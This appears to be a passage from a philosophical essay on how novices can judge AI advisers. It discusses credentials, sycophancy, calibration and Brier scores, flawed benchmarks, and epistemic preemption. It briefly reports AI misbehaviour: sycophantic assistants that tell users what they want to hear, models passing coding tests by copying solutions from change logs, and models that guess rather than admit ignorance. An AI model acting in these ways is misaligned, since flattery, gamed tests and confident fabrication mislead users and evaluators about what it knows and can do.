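Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement. A medical school certifies a student when its examiners judge that she has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Similarly, independent evaluators test AI systems, and public bodies approve some of them for particular uses, such as detecting skin cancer.

Such appraisals can correct a developer's claims. Manrique and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of American legal research tools that their makers had marketed as "hallucination-free". It found that the tools answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time. A lawyer's client couldn't have discovered this by questioning the tool.

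However, an appraisal can rank AI models accurately and still mislead a novice about how reliable they are. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the best model was right 90.5% of the time. The ranking of models on these questions closely matched their ranking on free-text answers (a correlation of 0.94), but the free-text scores were far lower. The multiple-choice test would therefore help a novice choose between two models but give her too high an opinion of both. Grundmann distinguishes finding the better expert from finding out whether someone is an expert at all. A person with only one chatbot to consult needs to find out whether it is an expert at all, and she can't infer that from a high ranking.

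Credentials are also weaker evidence of an AI system's abilities than of a person's. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or that a form has the wrong name on it. Lack and colleagues warn against the fallacy of composition, which they describe as inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. A model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly on rarer diseases or on scans from a different population. So an appraisal warrants deference only on questions like those the evaluators asked, and only if the developer hasn't substantially changed the system since.

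The appraiser may itself be a language model, since evaluators now often have one model mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If both models make the same error, the judge marks the wrong answer correct. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar problem with three models that classified students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed substantially with one another (a chance-corrected score of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but only moderately with the consensus of human raters (0.52 to 0.60). Someone who saw only the agreement between models would overestimate the quality of the classifications.

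This doesn't make AI judges worthless. Manrique and colleagues compared theirs with human experts who scored answers blind, and the rankings matched closely. The useful thing for a novice to look for is whether people who knew the right answers checked the marking at some point. (Even here the checking has limits. Three legal specialists reviewed the Colombian questions, and most areas of law had only one reviewer.)

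### Interests and sycophancy

If a novice has good evidence of bias in only one of two rival experts, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other expert more. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. He considers a bias that affects a whole field more troublesome, because the other experts a novice might ask would share it.

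The interests that can bias an AI adviser are its developer's. A novice can guess that a company might not want its chatbot to recommend a competitor's product. Nearly all developers also want users to like the answers enough to come back, and the effects of that interest are harder for her to see. Training a model on users' approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear. The tenant's assistant is an extreme case, because it would have told him the deposit was his whatever the law said. In Goldman's terms, it was a non-discriminating reflector of the tenant, so agreement from three such assistants would give him no evidence beyond his own opinion.

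An assistant may be only partly sycophantic, in which case its answers still carry some information, especially the unwelcome ones. Suppose an assistant can tell that the tenant hopes to get his deposit back. To use invented numbers, it says the deposit is his in 95% of cases where the law favours tenants and 60% of cases where the law favours landlords. If he started at 50%, this answer should make him only about 61% confident that the deposit is his. The opposite answer should move him much more. The assistant gives it in 40% of cases where the law favours landlords and only 5% of cases where the law favours tenants, so he should become about 89% confident that the landlord may keep the money.

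People's ordinary defences against bad advice may not help much with AI advisers. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) describes the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account, on which people more readily accept a message that fits what they already believe, and trust a source more if it seems to have made an effort to inform them. A sycophantic answer is designed to fit the user's beliefs. Length and detail used to be signs of effort, but a chatbot can now produce a long, detailed answer in a few seconds.

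The tenant can test the assistant in a way that he could not test a solicitor, who would remember him. He can start a new conversation, with any memory of the old one switched off, and ask the same question as if he were the landlord. If the assistant now says that the landlord may keep the deposit, its answer depends on who is asking, and the tenant has a reason to doubt both answers. If it gives the same verdict both times, he has one less reason for doubt, though it could still be wrong both times.

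### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria are sensible and that people already use them. But he argues that they cannot distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly, because using them well enough to make a difference takes expertise that novices lack.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that the experts are independent. Scientists constantly rely on one another's results, and how much they should do so varies from field to field. Only someone who knows the field can say whether its members defer too much, so a climate sceptic who attributes the consensus to "groupthink" raises a question that a novice can't settle. Conflicts of interest are also hard for a novice to judge. Sceptics take money from industry, but many climate scientists depend on grants, and Levy thinks it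 takes expertise to see why one kind of funding corrupts and the other doesn't. Appealing to meta-experts doesn't solve the problem, since the novice then has to decide which meta-experts to trust.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another. We rightly distrust such judgments, and Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts is doing something at least as unreliable. He thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust their researchers, and someone who trusts a contrarian broadcaster will trust the broadcaster's guests. Both apply the criteria, but the one who started out trusting the wrong sources ends up further from the truth.

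The objection applies to much of the evidence above. A novice can't measure how correlated two chatbots' errors are. If she discounts their agreement because of what Hossain and colleagues found, she is trusting three university researchers and whoever told her about their work.

Levy therefore thinks we should improve the signals novices already respond to instead of looking for better advice to give them. When buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller personally, societies developed trade associations and regulation to vouch for goods, and he thinks we urgently need something similar for information. He wants reliable sources to reach more people and widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims. For AI advisers, this might mean a label showing which kinds of question an independent body had tested a system on and how well the system did. Levy admits that such arrangements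 could give governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

His proposal seems right as far as it goes, but his pessimism about novices mainly concerns long-running disputes in which skilled people work to make the wrong side look credible. Disputes don't last when a criterion gives a clear answer, he says, because we have usually applied it already. That is plausible for climate change but less so for chatbots, which are new and change every few months. Their users may never have thought about how different chatbots are related. A person who counts three chatbots as three independent opinions is making a mistake that one sentence of explanation could correct. She still has to trust the explanation, but no one is trying to mislead her with a rival one.

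Some tests also need no expertise in the subject. If an assistant tells the tenant one thing and the supposed landlord the opposite, the tenant can know that at least one answer is false without knowing any tenancy law. Checking whether a cited article exists takes little more knowledge. Grundmann calls tests like these negative indicators, which can show that a source shouldn't be trusted on a question but not that it should. Levy's objection is much weaker against them, because a novice can recognize a contradiction without deciding which side is true.

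Grundmann looks to institutions for positive reasons to trust a source. He argues that laypeople may treat members of the scientific community as experts, at least in a minimal sense, because science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism. This trust is no longer justified if people learn, perhaps from journalists, that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. Levy could reply that this too requires trust, and that sceptics already claim the selection has broken down. But trust that responds to evidence of failure is better than trust that doesn't, even if a novice can't prove to a determined sceptic that hers is well placed.

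No chatbot has been selected that way, though some of the people who test chatbots have. The woman with two prescriptions can find out herself if a chatbot contradicts itself or invents references, and either is reason enough to call a pharmacist. But even if it passes all her tests, she won't know how often it is right about drug interactions unless someone has measured that.

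## What a track record and calibration can show

Suppose the woman with two prescriptions tries to measure her chatbot's accuracy herself by asking it about fifty pairs of drugs. She can't score the answers unless she knows which ones are right, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the chatbot. Goldman saw this difficulty when he suggested that track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert.

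A novice can't easily solve the problem by scoring only the exoteric answers, the ones she can check. A statement that anyone can check doesn't seem to belong to the expert's domain, so getting it right is no sign of expertise. Goldman's solution is that whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position, which can change over time. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right presumably has some way of knowing that other people lack, and a novice can conclude this without learning what it is.

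Repairs also let a novice check an expert. A driver who doesn't know what is wrong with his engine can still tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. A successful repair is unlikely to be luck if there were many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one medicine out of tens of thousands. The novice still needs a comparison, because many patients recover without treatment. Goldman therefore looks for treated systems that recover faster than untreated ones.

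Even then, a good outcome may show less than it seems to. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, you would have to compare many drivers assigned to different mechanics at random. The woman with two prescriptions is in a similar position if she takes both drugs and feels fine. If the combination harms one person in a hundred, she would probably have felt fine even if the chatbot was wrong to call it safe.

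So a novice usually needs someone else to compile the track record. The developers of the skin-lesion classifier did this by comparing its diagnoses with biopsies. A patient who reads their results has to trust them, but she doesn't have to judge any lesions herself. Track records are easier to compile for AI systems than for people. Testers can put the same thousand questions to several programs in a day, while a juror, as Goldman remarks, can't collect the past records of the expert witnesses in front of him.

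### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest thing to measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. If an adviser also states its confidence in each answer, testers can measure its calibration, which is how well that confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

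To find an adviser's calibration error, testers group its answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in a single number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect adviser scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

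Three hypothetical advisers are each right 80% of the time. The steady adviser always says it is 80% confident. The overconfident adviser always says 95%. The discriminating adviser says 99% on half the questions and 61% on the other half, and it is right at those rates.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 15 points | 0.1825 |
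| Discriminating | 80% | 0 | about 0.124 |

The steady adviser's score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The overconfident adviser does slightly better than that on its right answers but much worse on its wrong ones, so its score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. The discriminating adviser scores 0.0099 on the questions it answers with high confidence and 0.2379 on the rest, for an average of about 0.124.

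The overconfident adviser scores worse than the steady one by 0.0225, the square of its 15-point calibration error. The discriminating adviser scores better than the steady one by about 0.036 because it separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. That difference is the square of 19 points, the distance from 80% to both 99% and 61%.

Suppose the woman wants to be at least 90% sure before she skips a call to the pharmacist. The steady adviser never makes her that sure, so she always has to call. If she believes the overconfident adviser, she never calls, and she is wrong one time in five. Only the discriminating adviser tells her when to defer. It identifies half the calls as ones she can skip, with one mistake in a hundred.

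Someone who knows the overconfident adviser's record can correct for it by reading every "95%" as 80%. This makes it only as useful as the steady adviser, because the correction can't separate the answers that are more likely to be right from the rest. Perfect calibration is therefore a weaker recommendation than it sounds. The steady adviser is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to trust more.

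### How long a record has to be

An adviser that has answered 100 questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 3%. With that error rate, it would answer 100 questions correctly about 5% of the time (0.97^100), which is too often to rule out. In general, *n* answers without a mistake support an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the error rate. To be similarly confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong, testers would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. An adviser that got 80 out of 100 right might have a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%.

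Claims of very high confidence are especially hard to check. Suppose the discriminating adviser says "99%" fifty times and is right every time. An adviser whose "99%" answers were right only 95% of the time would also get all fifty right about one time in thirteen, although its error rate is five times what "99%" implies.

Short records mislead even more when people use them to pick the best system. If twenty chatbots are each right 80% of the time, make their errors independently, and are each tested on twenty questions, there is about a three in four chance that at least one gets 19 or more right. If that happens, someone who picks the top scorer will think it is right at least 95% of the time.

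Relying on early winners can also make track records a worse guide to who is accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of scientists estimating how often the same coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, updates her estimate with a varying amount of random error, and in effect predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's complete and correctly scored record. When the scientists moved their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records, the community was less accurate on average than when they only rated one another. Being consulted most was also a much less reliable sign of accuracy.

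Huang's explanation has two parts. At first some scientists have good records by luck, and their mistakes spread before the records have become informative. After that, everyone's estimates are so similar that even a long record can hardly tell them apart. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 72% has an expected score of 0.2104. It would take more than 8,000 tosses before that difference stood out clearly from chance. (Huang subtracts the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better, but the gap is the same.)

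Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited fifty rounds before consulting anybody, and less when half of them chose their informants at random. A similar model by Bruner and Holman, which Huang discusses, gives more optimistic results, partly because its agents learn only slowly whom to consult.

Huang's model shows that making records public and scoring them correctly is not always enough. It doesn't show that novices go wrong by trusting a good record, because its agents gather their own evidence. The problem of similar estimates applies fairly directly to language models, since their errors are strongly correlated. When several leading models make mostly the same mistakes, ranking them is little help in deciding which one to believe on the questions they all get wrong.

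### Why language models guess

The discriminating adviser would be much more useful than the other two, but common ways of grading language models give developers little reason to build it. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, begin their explanation with pretraining, the stage at which developers fit a model to a very large body of text. Models are often well calibrated after this stage, but the researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

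A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and developers could in principle train it to do so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, any guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

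The discriminating adviser shows how strong this incentive is. It scores 80% if it answers every question, but only 49.5% if it says "I don't know" whenever it is only 61% sure. Ranked by accuracy, the version that abstains falls far below the version that guesses, although it has the same knowledge and would be much safer for someone who can't check its answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" costs nothing. It then pays to answer only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. The version of the discriminating adviser that admits ignorance now averages 0.45 points per question, and the version that always guesses averages −1. (With a target of 75% the formula gives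 a penalty of three points, though the paper prints two.)

The argument about grading identifies an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much it affects any particular model. The researchers do give an example, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A user who didn't know the birthday could have caught the error by asking more than once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeat the case against accuracy-based grading in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), and say that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

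### Whether the wording gives a guess away

Chatbots rarely attach a percentage to an ordinary answer, so users have to judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording reveals. The study put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download and run, and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The prompt asked only for accurate and concise answers, so the models were not told to hedge.

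About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges still carried some information, appearing in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time, so the lack of a hedge was a poor reason to believe them. The researchers also calculated that, given one right and one wrong answer, the wording would correctly identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

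These results may not apply to the best current systems. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the questions were hard enough that the models got 39% of their answers wrong even when the question was clear. The study also measured the confidence expressed in the models' wording, which may differ from the probability a model would state if asked. A model could state fairly well-calibrated probabilities and still write every answer in the same assured tone, which is what most users see.

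### From the record to the present case

A track record, like an expert appraisal, is a guide only to questions like those already tested. Levy notes that experts often dispute whether someone's past successes are relevant to a new problem. During the Covid pandemic, for example, people disagreed about whether epidemiologists or economists were better placed to judge lockdowns.

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34% of general ones. The gap was more than 20 percentage points for every model. Someone who had come to trust one of these models on geography would therefore trust it too much on medicine. But more than half of the "specialist" questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, so the gap may have as much to do with trick questions as with specialist knowledge.

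A change in population can alter what a verdict means even if the system works exactly as before. Suppose a classifier marks 90% of malignant lesions as suspicious and 90% of harmless ones as harmless. If half the lesions in its test were malignant, its "suspicious" verdicts were right 90% of the time. Now a company offers it as an app to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a malignant lesion. It correctly flags 90 of those, but it also flags 990 harmless lesions, so only about 8% of its "suspicious" verdicts are right. Its "harmless" verdicts, on the other hand, are right 99.9% of the time. A user who only knew that the classifier was "90% accurate" would misjudge both. (The app could still be worth having, since an 8% chance of cancer is a good reason to see a dermatologist.)

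#### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

A record can also be misleading even on the tested questions. If a model saw the questions and answers during training, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions end up.

Programming tests can have these problems too, even though a computer can run the code to check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used programming test made from real changes to software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its questions had leaked, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI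 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change logs instead of solving the tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the withdrawal. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, the engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tasks rejected correct programs because their tests required details missing from the instructions. Others accepted incomplete programs because their tests checked too little. The engineers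 reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not have found faults in the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum discussion, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can't reach 80.3% without passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that checked too little. Others may have come from lucky guesses about the missing details, or from the model having seen the original solution. The faults therefore both lowered and inflated scores, and the final score doesn't show which effect was larger.

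Expert-written questions can have the same problem. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the corrected version, released in June, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If every error had been a wrong answer in the answer key, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the original test. The same page discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which matters when comparing an OpenAI model's score with a rival's.

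Answers in programming and mathematics are unusually easy to check. Tests in medicine or law depend more on the judgement of whoever wrote the answer key, and they have probably had less scrutiny. But the faults in the programming and mathematics tests came to light because the organisations kept checking and published what they found. A novice has more reason to trust a test with a public list of corrections than one whose makers have never reported a mistake.

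#### Updates to the model

Developers often change a chatbot while keeping its name, and the change can affect calibration as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, but noticeably less so after further training meant to make it more useful. A user who relied on the earlier measurements would have trusted the finished product's stated confidence too much.

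Goldman thinks we may infer that people trained by proven experts have comparable expertise themselves. The same inference is weaker from one version of a chatbot to the next, because retraining a model can make it worse at some tasks while improving it at others, whereas a pupil usually keeps what she has learned while learning more. The old version's record gives some reason to trust the new one, mainly because the same developers probably used similar methods, but the new version still needs to be tested.

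#### The user's part in the exchange

Test questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, but users' questions often don't. Someone who doesn't know that her kidney disease affects how her body handles a drug has no reason to mention it. Even a model that would answer the full question correctly might then give her the wrong advice.

Sadi and colleagues measured a simple version of this problem. They asked each question twice, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about "this chief". When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. It was right only on the full version in 97 of these cases and only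 on the incomplete version in 20.

The models also rarely warned the user. Only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model was assuming. Their wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones.

A model has a fair chance of noticing that a question about "this chief" is incomplete, because the gap is obvious. It might be even less likely to ask for missing details when a question about two drugs leaves out the patient's kidney disease, since that question looks normal. Published accuracy on complete questions therefore probably overstates accuracy for users who don't know what to include. These users are often novices, who have the most reason to rely on the published figure. To learn how well a chatbot serves them, testers would have to let ordinary people describe a problem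 in their own words and then score the conclusions those people reach.

### Records that anyone can check

Goldman's eclipse suggests a way around leaked questions, which is to ask about things that nobody knows yet. A system can publish the probability that a bill will pass by the end of the year, and in January anyone can score the forecast. No one could have put the answer in its training data, and a novice can check most such outcomes in a newspaper. (Some important questions never become checkable at all, which is a separate difficulty.)

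This works only if the forecast was made before the event. Researchers sometimes ask a language model about past events and treat its answers as forecasts, but the outcome may already be in the model's training data or in something it finds online. A forecaster also has to keep its failures public. Someone who runs ten forecasting systems and later deletes the nine worst can show an impressive record that means very little, for the same reason that the best of twenty chatbots looked better than it was.

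Brier scores for different sets of questions can't be compared directly either. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than the discriminating adviser's 0.124, though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular event. It is more useful to compare a forecaster's score with those of others on the same questions, including one who always states the overall frequency.

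Unsolved math problems can serve the same purpose as future events. Epoch AI has models attempt open problems from a public collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the official runs, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. According to the developers' published dates, every tested model's training data ended before the first of these solutions appeared, so no model could have learned a solution from that data.

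For some of the solutions, Epoch AI links to a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Anyone who installs the software can confirm that the steps of a research-level proof are valid, even if they couldn't follow the proof themselves. But a novice still depends on mathematicians to judge whether the formal statement expresses the original problem.

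## Whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Suppose a classifier with an excellent record classifies a patient's mole as harmless, but she has noticed that the mole changed shape last month. She could weigh that change against the verdict, or disregard the change and accept the verdict. Disregarding it is an example of preemption, in which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons on a question instead of being added to them.

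### From commands to beliefs

The idea that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about orders rather than beliefs. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to decide where their fence should go, and she bases her decision on the deeds. If one neighbour then rereads the deeds and obeys only if he agrees with her, there was no point in asking her. In a passage quoted by Himma in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Raz concludes that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". It replaces only those reasons, so the neighbour should stop arguing from the deeds, but he can still act on a discovery that the arbitrator took a bribe.

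According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", the usual way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following that person's directives than by deciding for yourself. Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that this is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A financial planner, for instance, doesn't acquire a right to give you orders just because obeying her would make you richer. The objection matters less for beliefs, because a source can be worth believing without having a right to be believed.

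Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's account to beliefs in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out Zagzebski's two conditions, either of which can justify treating another person's belief as authoritative. The believer must conscientiously judge one of the following:

- She is more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working out the answer herself.
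- She is more likely to end up with a belief that survives her own conscientious reflection by believing what the authority believes than by working out the answer herself.

A person judges conscientiously when she uses her faculties as well as she can to find the truth. Both conditions therefore depend on her judgment of the source, and she could meet either one even if that judgment is wrong.

Zagzebski derives her preemption thesis from these conditions. According to the thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces her other reasons on the matter, though she needn't forget them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a fine would be expensive, but neither affects her decision to stop.

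Arnon Keren reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about trust. As Jäger explains the argument, someone who tells you something invites you to trust her word, and accepting the invitation rules out precautions such as checking what she says against your own evidence. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren hasn't shown when it is rational to trust anyone so completely. The argument also needs a speaker who issues the invitation, and it is doubtful that a skin-lesion classifier does so. The argument therefore gives little support to preemption by AI systems.

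### Undercutting

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption by appealing to undercutting defeaters, which remove a reason's support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Their defence therefore doesn't give authorities any special power over other people's reasons. In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Grundmann illustrates undercutting defeaters with Fred, who sees some red-looking widgets and then learns from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are.

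Grundmann thinks an expert's judgment has the same effect on a layperson's reasons. The expert has probably considered all the relevant evidence the layperson has, and has weighed it better. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's judgment, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. That difference is most likely a mistake, because the expert's confidence was already the best available response to that evidence.

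Suppose a program estimates from a photograph that a lesion has a 2% chance of being malignant. The patient notes that the lesion is small and symmetrical, and lowers her own estimate to 1%. If the program already used these features, which are visible in the photograph, she has counted them twice.

Grundmann limits the argument to reasons that belong to the expert's field. It also works only if the layperson has no reason to think any of the following:

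- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert relied on considerations from outside the field.
- The same evidence could rationally support more than one answer.

This version lets the patient use what she noticed last month, because a single photograph can't show that a mole has changed. It is therefore closer than one might expect to the total evidence view, on which a verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the others. Grundmann considers such exceptions atypical. That is plausible for human experts, since a good dermatologist would ask whether the mole had changed, but the exceptions are probably common with AI systems. A classifier may receive only a photograph, and a chatbot may have no information about a user's kidney disease unless she mentions it. The user can sometimes remove the exception by supplying the missing fact and asking again, as Lange suggests.

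In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* (2021), Hauswald criticizes attempts to qualify Zagzebski's thesis. He argues that some qualified versions can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Grundmann's conditions do allow such disagreement, at least when the layperson knows something relevant that the authority doesn't.

### The track-record argument

Lange rejects a view he calls AI Preemptionism. On this view, when a recognised artificial epistemic authority gives an output on a question in its domain, the user should let that output replace her independent reasons for and against the claim.

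Lange thinks the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons is even more tempting when the authority is an AI system than when it is a human. Some narrow systems are more accurate than experts, don't get tired, and give more reproducible results. They can also improve much faster than a person. Lange adds that they operate without social or economic pressures, but this is less convincing, because their developers have commercial interests that can affect what the systems tell people.

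The main argument for preemption, whether by people or machines, is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose a user and an AI system answer the same yes/no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their answers then fall into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 63% | 7% |
| **User wrong** | 27% | 3% |

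They disagree in 34% of cases, and the AI is right in about 79% of those (27 out of 34). If the user always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrides it in a random quarter of their disagreements, she corrects 1.75 points' worth of its errors and introduces 6.75 points' worth of her own, so her accuracy falls to 85%. (The fall doesn't depend on the errors being independent. She always loses a quarter of the 20-point gap between the AI's accuracy and hers.)

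Raz concludes that a person can reach the authority's level only through complete preemption, in which the authority's verdict replaces her own reasons. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Lackey reports that people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, while rats always choose it. The rats are right 75% of the time, but people who match the frequencies at random are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

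Lackey accepts that overriding an authority can do harm, but denies that this supports preemption. A person could count her own reasons and still follow the authority every time, because she gives its verdict enough weight to outweigh them. In the example, when the two disagree, the AI's verdict favours its answer by 9 to 1 and the user's opinion favours the opposite answer by 7 to 3, so the combined odds are about 3.9 to 1 in favour of the AI's answer. A user who weighed the two opinions correctly would therefore never override the AI, and she would be right 90% of the time, the same as a user who ignored her own opinion.

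Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that even if the two policies lead to the same verdicts, they still differ in confidence, because evidence with any weight must move the user's confidence at least slightly away from the authority's. That is true, but in this example her confidence should move. The AI is right about 95% of the time when she agrees with it (63 out of 66) and 79% of the time when she doesn't, so staying at 90% in both cases would ignore useful information.

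This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the user's opinion is only a poorer reading of evidence the AI has already used, so that she agrees with the AI 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She is still right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but now the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees. She is what Goldman called a non-discriminating reflector, and Grundmann is correct that her opinion should be given no weight. Much of the dispute about preemption therefore depends on whether the person knows anything that the authority hasn't taken into account.

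Lackey also argues that some policies would do better than always following an authority, such as following it except when one knows or is certain that it is wrong. Suppose the user can recognise a certain kind of case, perhaps blurred photographs, that makes up 5% of the total, and that in these cases the AI is right 50% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. If she relies on her own judgment there and follows the AI everywhere else, her accuracy rises by 1.5 points (5% of 30 points), from 90% to 91.5%.

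Hexsel, drawing on another paper by Grundmann, objects that certainty is a bad way to choose the exceptions. Laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Hexsel adds that a layperson is rarely in a position to *know* that an expert is wrong.

Outside the special class, the AI is right about 92% of the time and the user about 69%. If she mistakes some ordinary cases for members of the class, her overrides will raise her accuracy only if at least 43% of the cases she picks belong to it. She may also find it hard to learn from experience whether she is choosing well, because only about 50 of every 1,000 cases are in the class. So there can be good exceptions to following an authority, but a person needs evidence of her own reliability in those cases, not just a feeling of certainty.

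### Reasons the authority lacks

Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński decided to fly over one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should take a different route. The instructor didn't explain why, but Bocheński did as he was told. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński's reasons were good and that the instructor didn't know about them. He asks what entitles a layperson to assume that an authority has already considered her reasons.

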